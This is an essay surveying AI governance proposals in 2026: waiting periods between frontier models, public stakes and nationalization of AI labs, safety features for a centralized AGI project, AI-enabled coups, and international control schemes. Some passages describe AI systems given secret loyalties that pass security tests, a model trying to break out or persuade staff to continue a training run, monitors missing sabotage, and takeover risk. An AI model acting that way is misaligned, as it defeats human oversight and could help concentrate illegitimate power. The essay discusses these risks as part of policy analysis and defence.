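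Detailed models include that effect. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay fully automated AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds a delay of about four months for superintelligence. The delay is small because researchers keep working with a model that is only slightly worse. The two results agree partly because both come from the AI Futures Project's model. Both fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing would provide, so most of the slowdown would have to come from his capability thresholds. Lifland also makes the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, a company could try to avoid the wait by upgrading its models in steps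 too small to count as significant.

### Anthropic's own version

Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself before it uses a new frontier model to make future models more capable, although safety and security staff may use the model during that time. It has also moved staff from capability research to safety and security, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

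Anthropic has delayed training its next model until at least January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that the company had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Lifland calculates that the training delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait would delay fully automated research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up. The security fixes may matter more than either delay, since a slowdown achieves little if a thief can steal the model and continue developing it.

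The Straits Times report suggests that investor pressure helps explain why Anthropic chose a 14-day delay when Amodei recommends at least 60 days. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading doesn't prove much, but investors evidently didn't see a short delay as a disaster. A company that waited 90 days alone would take a bigger risk, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A law would spare it the risk of falling behind domestic rivals by making them wait too.

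### The case for stopping

Lifland thinks companies should stop all research on more capable AI as soon as possible. He argues that nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence, so the world needs many years, longer than any wait between models would provide. He thinks the United States should use a pause to show China that it is serious and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he thinks American companies should resume their research, but go only as fast as they must to stay ahead.

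A pause is justified if Lifland is right about how long alignment will take, and it is easier to verify that a company has stopped training than that it is training at the right speed. The ban bill from Sanders and Casar would also pause advanced development. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits of AI are so large, and because he believes that companies can build it safely. The last reason matters most, because nobody should want to build powerful AI first if companies can't build it safely.

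In June, Anthropic said it would support a pause if several well-funded labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic has since voluntarily delayed a model, which counts against his view, although Lifland estimates that the delay amounts to a long weekend.

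Leicht considers a pause a blunder if the country that pauses later has to resume from a worse position. Pacing would instead adjust companies' speed to what security and society could cope with. A pause could also fail more suddenly than a slowdown, because it would depend on one political decision that the next president could reverse.

### The case against any slowing

Some opponents would reject even a short wait, because every month of delay postpones the benefits of AI. Improve the News Foundation's summary of the debate also presents the argument that people learn to defend themselves against a technology partly by using it. Both arguments are weaker against the AI Futures Project's compute shares than against a halt, because the shares would give customers more access to existing models. They also apply less well to a 60-day wait, since the company could sell the new model in the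 meantime.

Opponents also fear that foreign rivals would overtake the United States if it slowed AI development. But Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the country could slow down without being overtaken because it has a ninefold advantage over China in AI computing power.

The practical objections are harder to answer. The AI Futures Project says the US government could already require pacing. A reader of its proposal replied that no existing law mentions shares of computing power or limits on capability. The Defense Production Act exists to make factories produce more, not less. The Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that emergency economic powers don't authorise tariffs, and it would probably be just as sceptical of using them to slow research. The reader estimated that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. On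 the AI Futures Project's own forecasts, companies would have fully automated programming long before then.

Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. It can do so after a disaster, but it would then adopt whatever text was ready, which is a good reason to draft a pacing law now. With SB 27, a state has at least proposed one that would take effect within four months. Federal politics may also be shifting. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, although President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

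Other readers distrusted the government more than the companies. A president with the power to decide how fast each lab may develop AI could punish an enemy by calling its models unsafe, a worry the Pentagon dispute makes plausible. Lifland and colleagues accept that risk assessments could be abused this way, but they think a compute cap is safer because the same percentage applies to everyone and an official who ignored a violation would be easier to catch.

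### What would end each restriction

| Restriction | What would end it |
|---|---|
| Complete halt (AI Futures Project) | Inspectors are ready to enforce a milder rule |
| Shares of computing power | No set end; officials adjust the shares as they measure capabilities |
| Nine-month rule | Each model becomes available for research after nine months, but the rule continues |
| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days pass, unless an agency extends the wait |
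| Amodei's capability thresholds | Safety and security catch up with the model's abilities |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security |
| Lifland's pause | A deal with China replaces it, or the talks fail and China races |

A fixed waiting period is easy to enforce, but it ends whether or not anyone has learned that the model is safe. Legislators could make 60 days the minimum and extend the wait until outside evaluators finish their tests. The evaluators would then need a deadline too, because a slow evaluator could otherwise turn the wait into an indefinite ban.

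OpenAI has proposed ending restrictions when safety work succeeds. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and keep to them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would help but warn that companies could game them. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

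Pachocki's milestone would need a numerical threshold. Suppose the limits could rise once monitors missed fewer than 1% of sabotage attempts. To establish this with 95% confidence, outside testers would have to stage about 300 attempts, and the monitors would have to catch every one. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of sabotage the testers had thought of.

Lifting a restriction could also be dangerous. If the company in the earlier example went straight back from using 20% of its chips for research to using 66%, its research computing power would more than triple, and it would also have all the ideas its researchers had accumulated during the restriction. A law could avoid this by raising the limit a few percentage points at a time, with new tests after each step.

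## Public ownership and a single national project

Pacing would slow AI companies down but leave them privately owned. Other proposals would make the public a part-owner of the companies, nationalize them, or have the government run AI development itself. Some supporters want to prevent a catastrophe, others want to keep the technology away from foreign rivals, and others want the public to share the profits. These aims can conflict. A government that earns dividends from an AI company has a reason to want fast releases, and the secrecy that protects a laboratory from spies also makes it harder for journalists to investigate.

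### A share of the profits

On 2 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote with them, send representatives to company boards and pay dividends to Americans. Three days later President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had been privately pitching a government stake to officials well before Sanders went public. By July Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give up 5% of its shares, according to Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

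Investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. A 50% stake in both companies combined would be worth roughly $2,700 per American, and a 5% stake about $270. Nobody could spend that money soon, because OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026. Giving away 5% might be a cheap way for OpenAI to avoid a 50% tax.

The best argument for public ownership of shares in AI companies is that AI may replace much paid work. If wages fall while profits rise, people who own nothing would lose out, and a public fund would make everyone an owner. A tax on profits could also raise money to support these people without giving the government votes in a company, but shares would gain value if the company grew.

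Owning shares would make the government a less impartial regulator. Suppose officials are considering a safety hold that would cost a company $10 billion in profit. At the 21% corporate tax rate, the Treasury would lose $2.1 billion. If the government also owned half the company, it would lose half of the remaining $7.9 billion, for a total of about $6 billion. With a 5% stake, the total would be only about $2.5 billion. *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly warns that public and private decisions become hard to tell apart when Washington is regulator, customer and shareholder at once.

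Congress could reduce the conflict by giving the fund non-voting shares and keeping its managers away from the regulators. But Sanders wants the votes so that the government can block decisions that might harm Americans (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Shares are poorly suited to this, because shareholders mostly elect directors and may never hear about a dangerous training run. A regulator with inspectors could stop such a run without the government owning any part of the company.

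It was also unclear how the government would get the shares, because, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, no legal mechanism for a public stake existed. But the Trump administration had already acquired stakes in roughly 20 companies, by the Cato Institute's count, so a voluntary deal would not have been unusual.

### Taking over failed companies, or all of them

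In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose that the government take over the two companies only if investors abandon them. They doubt that either company will ever be sustainably profitable, because a frontier model is expensive to train and outdated within months, while competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. The government would split each company in two. The researchers would work in national laboratories overseen by Congress, and the data centres would become utilities, like water or electricity suppliers, with local or regional owners and strictly regulated prices.

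This trigger is clear, but it is unrelated to danger. It would leave a company private if its model was profitable, even if nobody could control that model, and would turn a company with a harmless but unprofitable model into a public agency. Schneier and Sanders don't see this as a problem because they treat AGI as a fanciful goal. But even if they are right about AGI, their plan to pay researchers like civil servants would be a problem. Google and Meta could hire anyone who refused the salary, leaving the government with the company's buildings and a model that would soon be out of date.

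The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to seize AI companies without waiting for a failure. In an October column, Ackerman described AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Some readers mistook this for a plea to bail the companies out, so Ackerman clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act. However, neither that act nor the Constitution permits seizure without payment.

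Ackerman's better point is that outsiders can't tell whether the labs are building technology that could cause human extinction or committing fraud. But inspectors could find that out without confiscating anything. Ackerman also objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the national security state, but seizure would give their models to that same state.

### The project that Aschenbrenner expected

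Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government takeover in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 officials would be asking whether the United States needed an AGI version of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers working at a secure site.

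He was right that Washington would become deeply involved. By December 2026 the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos, the White House had a Super Intelligence Force, and the Commerce Department had forced two models offline. But nobody had merged the labs. The White House had signed an accord that left companies to check themselves, and the Pentagon had tried to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain, even though a single national project would need the country's best researchers. He could still be right about a merger, since his dates leave time for one.

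There are good reasons to doubt that the government will take full ownership. American officials have long credited private competition for the country's lead in technology. Google and Meta have also built their long-term plans around their AI labs, so separating the labs from their parent companies would be slow and provoke lawsuits. And the government can get most of what it wants for national security through soft nationalization, in which it gradually gains control through rules and contracts.

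The first of these reasons has become weaker, since an administration that buys shares in 20 companies is not devoted to free markets. The practical obstacles have grown along with the companies' valuations, but the government might get around them without buying the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that it could use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept contracts and to control the supply of chips. Nobody outside the project could then train a frontier model. Whether courts would allow this is disputed.

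| Proposal | Main aim | What would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's 5% stakes | Shared profits | The companies agree |
| Trump's "partnership" | Shared profits, and making AI more popular | A deal with the companies |
| Senator Sanders's 50% tax | Shared profits, and power to block harmful decisions | Congress passes the bill |
| Schneier and Sanders's national laboratories | AI as a public service | Investors abandon the companies |
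| Ackerman's seizure | Taking a dangerous weapon from its private owners | Nothing more, as the danger already justifies it |
| Aschenbrenner's project | Security and a lead over China | Officials realise that AGI is close |

Only Aschenbrenner's project depends on AI becoming more capable, and he specified no test that would set it off.

### Uranium and General Motors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the closest American precedent for public ownership of a dangerous technology. It transferred the Manhattan Project from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The government owned all the material that could fuel a bomb and nearly all the plants that made it, although companies and universities ran many of the sites under contract. Information about weapons was secret as soon as it existed. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors.

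The act shows that a government can own a technology and still rely on private expertise. But taxpayers had paid for almost the whole industry, so the government had no shareholders to buy out or customers to disappoint. Uranium is also much easier to guard than a file of model weights. Even so, the American monopoly on the bomb lasted only until the Soviet test of 1949.

The commission's later history suggests that public ownership does not guarantee caution. The commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and critics complained that it put promotion first. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government AI project would need an outside regulator for the same reason.

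The rescue of General Motors in 2009 was much faster. The carmaker was running out of money, so the government provided about $50 billion, pushed out the chief executive and took 61% of the reorganised company. It then left most business decisions to managers and sold its last shares in 2013, at a loss of roughly $11 billion. This is a useful model for the failure that Schneier and Sanders foresee, but a healthy AI company would have no reason to accept such terms. The government also intended to save jobs and then sell its stake, whereas a government that took over a lab because its models were dangerous might never be able to sell it safely.

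### Inside a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development, but asks how it could do so more safely. The paper mentions four priorities for such a project but gives only three: leaders should keep assessing how hard it is to align AI with human intentions, keep the option of abandoning the race to AGI, and plan from the start for what happens afterwards, including how to use an advantage over other countries without violence.

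The paper then proposes seven safety features.

| Feature | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed ability |
| Pause protocols | Any technical worker can halt training, and work resumes only after a safety case |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts with legal authority from Congress approve or forbid major steps |
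| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track China's progress and plan for crises, including theft of the model and a coup from within |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check that other countries are keeping an agreement |
| Plan for automated research | The board limits what AI researchers may do and how much they may speed up the work |

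The pause protocol borrows from Toyota, where any worker can stop the production line. A technician who saw a model trying to break out would contact a designated senior colleague, who would stop the training run. This colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, so the model couldn't persuade them to let the run continue. A justification would follow within the hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt.

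Technical teams would have to present a safety case to the board before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it more access. Each step would need a supermajority. Suppose a five-member board is considering a dangerous step, and each member has a 30% chance of wrongly approving it. If they judge independently, a simple majority of three or more will approve it 16% of the time, but a supermajority of four or more only 3%. The advantage of requiring a supermajority shrinks if the members all rely on the same flawed evidence.

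A single project could set one pause threshold for everybody, with no careless American competitor to ignore it. But it would still be competing with China, and its leaders might exaggerate China's progress to justify taking risks. Several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that false estimates of German progress had made them less careful. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes keeping the geopolitics division strictly separate from the teams building AGI.

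The rules on automated research are among the hardest to keep. If AI made research 30 times as fast, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it, so the paper recommends a hard limit on the speed-up. It also concedes that it may become possible to train a very advanced model before anyone can write a watertight safety case for it. A project that followed its own rules would then have to stop, perhaps for years, and a president who had created it to beat China would find that decision difficult.

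### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies preparation for advanced AI, concludes that centralization is probably harmful but is very uncertain about this. Centralization would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because regulation could also slow the race and teams inside a single project might compete with each other. Rival companies also have some reason to expose each other's unsafe models.

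Merging American AI labs could ease or worsen the race with China. Suppose American labs are 12 months from AGI and Chinese labs are 18. Merging three equal American labs would give one team three times the research chips. By the formula that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, progress would be about 1.64 times as fast (3^0.45), even with no extra researchers. The merged project would finish in about seven months. Its lead would grow from six months to almost eleven, and it could use the extra time for safety work. But if China also merged its labs and sped up by the same factor, the American lead would shrink to less than four months. Bureaucracy could also slow the merged project, and leaders who had promised to beat China might find it hard to pause at the crucial time.

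Merging the labs into a single project might improve security, since thieves would have fewer targets and the government could help protect the project. If each of three labs has a 10% chance of losing its model to a thief in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 27%. A single project with the same defences would have a 10% chance, but that would rise if it attracted more attacks, reaching 27% with three times as many equally good attempts. The government could also provide strong security to several private labs, so preventing theft is by itself a weak reason to merge them.

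Forethought's strongest objection to centralization is that it would concentrate power. Its judgement depends on how likely an AI takeover is. Suppose a single project would cut that risk by a tenth but add three percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship. If the two outcomes are equally bad, merging the labs makes sense only when the risk of takeover is above 30%. Forethought puts the risk from misaligned AI below 10%. People who accept the AI Futures Project's figure of 75% for development at full speed could use the same reasoning to support a merger.

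Forethought also doesn't think centralization is inevitable. Training costs will push companies to merge, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their training costs. Governments can also stop a leader from getting too far ahead by requiring it to sell competitors access to models almost as good as its best.

### Orders that nobody can refuse

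Anyone trying to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers willing to shoot and officials willing to carry out orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove that need. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that go undetected in every security test and appear only when the coup begins. A small group could also keep for itself the AI systems that are best at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

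If a plot needs 50 people and each has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 8%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only three people, the chance rises to 86%. Real conspirators choose their helpers carefully, but they also benefit from needing fewer.

An automated laboratory would be especially vulnerable. Today, a director who wanted to give a model a secret loyalty would probably have to involve engineers, who could resign or call a journalist. Once AI systems do the research, the director could give the order to them instead, and they would not resign. The staff's right to halt training, which Hastings-Woodhouse relies on, would offer little protection if the laboratory had hardly any staff.

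Having a single project would remove other checks too. No rival company would have both the expertise to find a secret loyalty and a reason to reveal it. Congress could threaten to cut the project's budget, but the threat would be ineffective if the project earned its own money. Judges could rule against the project, but they rely on others to enforce their orders. Secrecy would make these problems harder to notice. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that only a few congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president.

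The danger might extend to other countries. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved quickly enough. According to Ma, David Sacks fears that even with far less power, a government could use AI it owned to rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour.

Private ownership doesn't remove the problem, because a chief executive could also build secret loyalties into an AI system, and voters can't remove one. The objection applies to any single project, but it is strongest against a government project, because a government already controls an army and a police force.

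Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that outside auditors check AI systems for secret loyalties, that several institutions have access to the most capable AI, and that the military buy critical AI from more than one supplier. They also recommend rules that make AI systems refuse to help with a coup. A model that refuses illegal orders would partly replace the employees who once refused them, as long as the person giving the orders couldn't retrain it.

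*AI centralization and the One Ring* says governing a single national project "could be the highest-stakes constitutional design question in history". Forethought suggests limiting such a project to the first stage of training and safety tests. The project could then give several companies models almost as good as its best, which they would adapt and sell. The law could also forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But Forethought admits it has seen no plan that seems nearly robust enough, and asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the rules. Sharing models with Congress, the courts and several companies is therefore more reliable than a promise of restraint, as long as it starts before the project has a large lead.

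### Shares for the whole world

Bostrom would keep AGI in one or more private companies but let investors everywhere buy shares. Each company's home government would still regulate it and could halt development until it met safety standards, but would promise not to seize the company or impose punitive taxes on it. Foreign governments, including rivals, could also invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. Bostrom hopes that Chinese investors with a stake in an American company would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

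He compares this with a Manhattan Project, which would need huge public funding and exclude the 96% of people who don't live in the United States. On the Gini index of inequality, where 1 means one person owns everything, he scores a national project at 0.96, assuming Americans share it equally and everyone else gets nothing. He estimates worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. He thinks multinational projects could be fairer than a national one, but slower to set up, and harder to protect from spies if they drew staff from many countries. His own model could start at once, because it uses ordinary company law and resembles the present situation.

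The comparison of inequality is less favourable than it looks because it treats a share as equal to a vote, but a poor American has one vote and may have no shares. Bostrom's example also includes shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of a company in 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would control 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but founders are unlikely to choose that arrangement.

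Protecting investors could also weaken security. To make seizure harder, Bostrom suggests putting data centres in several countries and perhaps giving foreign governments keys that would let enough of them, acting together, switch off American data centres. This would restrain a president who tried to take over a lab. However, data centres abroad would give spies more places to steal the model from, and foreign governments could use their keys to win a trade dispute.

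## International stewardship and the Chinese model of state steering

US law doesn't bind laboratories in China. If the US government slows its own companies, Chinese ones may overtake them. If it takes over its companies, the Chinese government may conclude that the United States is building a weapon. The right time for either government to act therefore depends partly on how the other would respond.

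### Would slowing down let China win?

On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that if Congress regulated AI heavily, "we'll lose the race to China", according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

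Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* explains why losing might matter so much. AI could replace the people a dictatorship relies on for surveillance and repression, just as it could replace the soldiers in a coup, so a dictatorship with the best AI might be very hard to dislodge. Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models, so it would benefit from a policy that keeps China behind, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

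The best reply is that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which distil American models and use methods that American researchers discovered. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimate that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely.

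If Chinese companies would need 12 months to close a six-month gap after American progress stopped, they are moving at half of full American speed. The same calculation gives a third for a four-month gap and two-thirds for an eight-month gap. American companies could therefore slow to about two-thirds of full speed and stay ahead even on the least favourable estimate, but a complete halt would have to end within a year.

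The estimates come from people who want AI development to slow down, and Chinese companies might invest more in their own research once they had less to copy. Still, mtslive's *America First* points out a tension in the opposing view, since some people who fear that China would overtake a slower America also say that Chinese progress depends on American progress.

Theft also makes racing less attractive. If spies can copy a new model within a month, a six-month research lead is only a one-month lead. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the United States could end up further ahead if it slowed its research while quickly improving its security. Better security would weaken the case for slowing down in one respect, because if China couldn't copy American work, it wouldn't slow down when America did, though it would also have further to go to catch up.

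Beijing may be competing to deploy AI rather than to build the most advanced models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind America's and winning by putting them into robots, drones and weapons faster. A few months' wait between American frontier models would hardly affect that contest.

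None of this shows that the United States could slow down alone for long. Lifland and colleagues think that domestic pacing can gain at most about a year if China doesn't follow, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

### When control looks like rearmament

A government that takes control of its AI companies to make AI safer may alarm its rival. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts see Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon, and its engineers' work inside the NSA, as proof that Washington won't let a company's safety commitments obstruct national security. American analysts often describe China's private labs as effectively nationalized. Both views are hard to dispel because they are partly right.

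A Chinese breakthrough could also push Washington towards direct control, and evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold could do the same in Beijing. If American officials moved the country's best researchers to a secure site because they feared losing control of a model, Chinese officials would see the secrecy but not the reason for it, and might merge their own labs in response. Washington could then cite the merger as a reason to hurry. American officials could reduce this risk by telling Beijing why they were acting, but only if Beijing believed them.

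The Cairo Review also criticises Anthropic for claiming both that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that America should keep a decisive lead over China. It argues that the more dangerous AI sounds, the stronger the case for denying it to China, and the more any American safety rule looks to Beijing like containment. The warning about Beijing's reaction is fair, but both claims could still be true.

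Sudden restrictions may also make foreign customers less willing to rely on American models. When the US government forced Fable 5 offline, these customers learned that they could lose access to an American model without notice. The Cairo Review expects some of them to switch to publicly downloadable Chinese models that no government can recall.

### How Beijing steers

China's leading AI developers are mostly private or partly private companies. The state directs them through many separate channels, an approach The Cairo Review calls "state steering".

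| Channel | How it works |
|---|---|
| Registration | A company that offers a generative AI service to the public may have to pass a security assessment and file details with regulators |
| Procurement | Public bodies and state-owned companies are large customers, so developers build what they want |
| Computing power | State-owned companies build large computing centres, and officials influence who gets to use them |
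| Party channels | Party organisations inside companies and informal guidance from officials convey what the leadership expects |

The state sometimes takes a small stake in a company too. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and got a seat on the subsidiary's board.

If soft nationalization means controls that move decisions out of a company, China has gone much further than the United States. But its controls were not designed mainly to prevent catastrophes, and much of the testing before a public launch checks for forbidden political content. The 2023 rules on generative AI also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they have the same gap as American rules that apply only at release.

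Beijing has practical reasons not to go further. It could seize a lab more easily than Washington could, but it needs engineers who can leave, founders who expect to get rich, and researchers who keep up with work abroad. A lab that spent its time reporting to ministries might fall behind even if the state gave it all the chips it wanted. According to the Cairo Review, China is more likely to stifle its companies gradually than to intervene too late, whereas the United States risks a rushed, legally improvised takeover after a crisis.

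The essay also finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in China's military industry, the way Anthropic and OpenAI are in America's. This is less reassuring than it would be if journalists could investigate the Chinese army.

### Five conditions for a Chinese takeover

The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which Beijing might consider harder measures:

1. A lab or model becomes indispensable but resists state guidance, especially on military, security or social matters.
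2. A major incident occurs, such as a serious cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, large-scale unrest, or a flow of politically sensitive information that regulators can't control.
3. War or an acute crisis breaks out, for instance over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
4. American or allied labs cross a dangerous capability threshold while China depends on private companies whose incentives differ from the state's.
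5. The state loses control of computing power, perhaps because leading labs use foreign data centres or foreign capital.

The essay considers the fourth condition perhaps the most important. It is also the one American policy affects most directly, since Beijing would have less reason to act if the US government visibly kept its labs below the threshold. The second condition covers both an uncontrolled political story and a biological weapon, so a state takeover in China wouldn't necessarily mean officials had found a threat to human survival.

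Even under these conditions, Beijing would probably begin with stricter licences, compulsory access to models, more party staff inside the company and limits on foreign users. The Cairo Review expects formal nationalization only if those measures failed. These are one analyst's predictions; China has published no such list.

China's public position on AI risk was becoming more explicit in late 2026. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Such standards could apply to models during training, a stage the registration rules largely miss. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already showed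 signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

The *Qiushi* essay is evidence against Astral Codex Ten's argument that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, though the essay is not official policy. Astral Codex Ten had reasoned that if they did believe in it, they would worry more about being a year or two behind. China also has a selfish reason to publicise the danger, because it is behind and would benefit from a joint slowdown. An agreement could still be worth something to the United States, since China would have a reason to keep an agreement it expected to benefit from.

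### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States has tried before to put a dangerous technology under international control while it was ahead. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, proposed to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards, and license and inspect other nuclear activities. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the system of control was working.

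Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then discuss how to enforce the ban. The Soviets feared that inspectors would expose their country while the Americans kept their monopoly, and the Americans feared disarming and then finding that inspectors couldn't get in. At the end of the year ten of the commission's twelve members backed the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

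Better sequencing might not have saved the plan. Stalin already had a bomb programme and good spies, and he probably would not have accepted serious inspections in any order. But the dispute shows that an AI agreement would need an order of steps both sides can accept. A leader that has to stop first risks its lead, while a follower that has to open its data centres first reveals its weaknesses and gets only a promise in return.

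Countries can reduce this problem by exchanging concessions in small steps. If each side makes ten equal concessions and inspects each of the other's before making its next one, a side that cheats gains at most one-tenth of the total. This method would suit shutting down training clusters, which a country can restart if the other side cheats, but not sharing research, because a country can't take back an algorithm once a rival has read it.

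Verification was difficult in 1946 because a nuclear plant could serve both peaceful and military purposes. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which preceded Baruch's plan, concluded that inspecting national plants wasn't enough and that an international body had to own them. The same AI chips can answer customers' questions or train a new model, so governments again have to choose between monitoring the chips and owning them.

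### Inspectors for computing power

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), possibly with China as a member. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but doesn't own them. Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check that none has gone missing. If they find a violation, the agency's board can refer it to the UN Security Council.

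An international AI agency could count chips much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts uranium. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, notes that an agreement's political feasibility may depend on whether countries can check each other's compliance. But the IAEA has an easier job in one respect, because it mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China, and each could veto any punishment in the Security Council. Its findings would still help if each country mainly wanted to know when the other had broken the agreement, so that it could stop complying too.

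### A single laboratory, or a company of countries

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes international ownership instead. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would share the benefits and ban all other advanced AI development, but would still allow less general AI. *Taking control* (2023), a related proposal, would have MAGIC work in closed facilities on an isolated network, and would limit computing power worldwide to prevent anyone else from racing it.

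This would end competition between projects, but it would concentrate power even more than a single national project would. Hausenloy and colleagues say they don't address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or how countries would enforce it, the same questions over which the Baruch Plan failed.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that the satellite company Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses. Eleven countries set up Intelsat in 1964 to own a global communications satellite system. The United States initially held about 61% of Intelsat, but its allies joined because they got a service they couldn't easily have built alone.

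In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill proposes an international AGI project led by a small group of democracies. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and members would ban frontier training outside the project. They would also divide control of the chips and model weights so that no single government could take the technology for itself. MacAskill wants a temporary monopoly on AGI that also keeps the leading country from becoming a dictatorship, but he is not confident of all the details.

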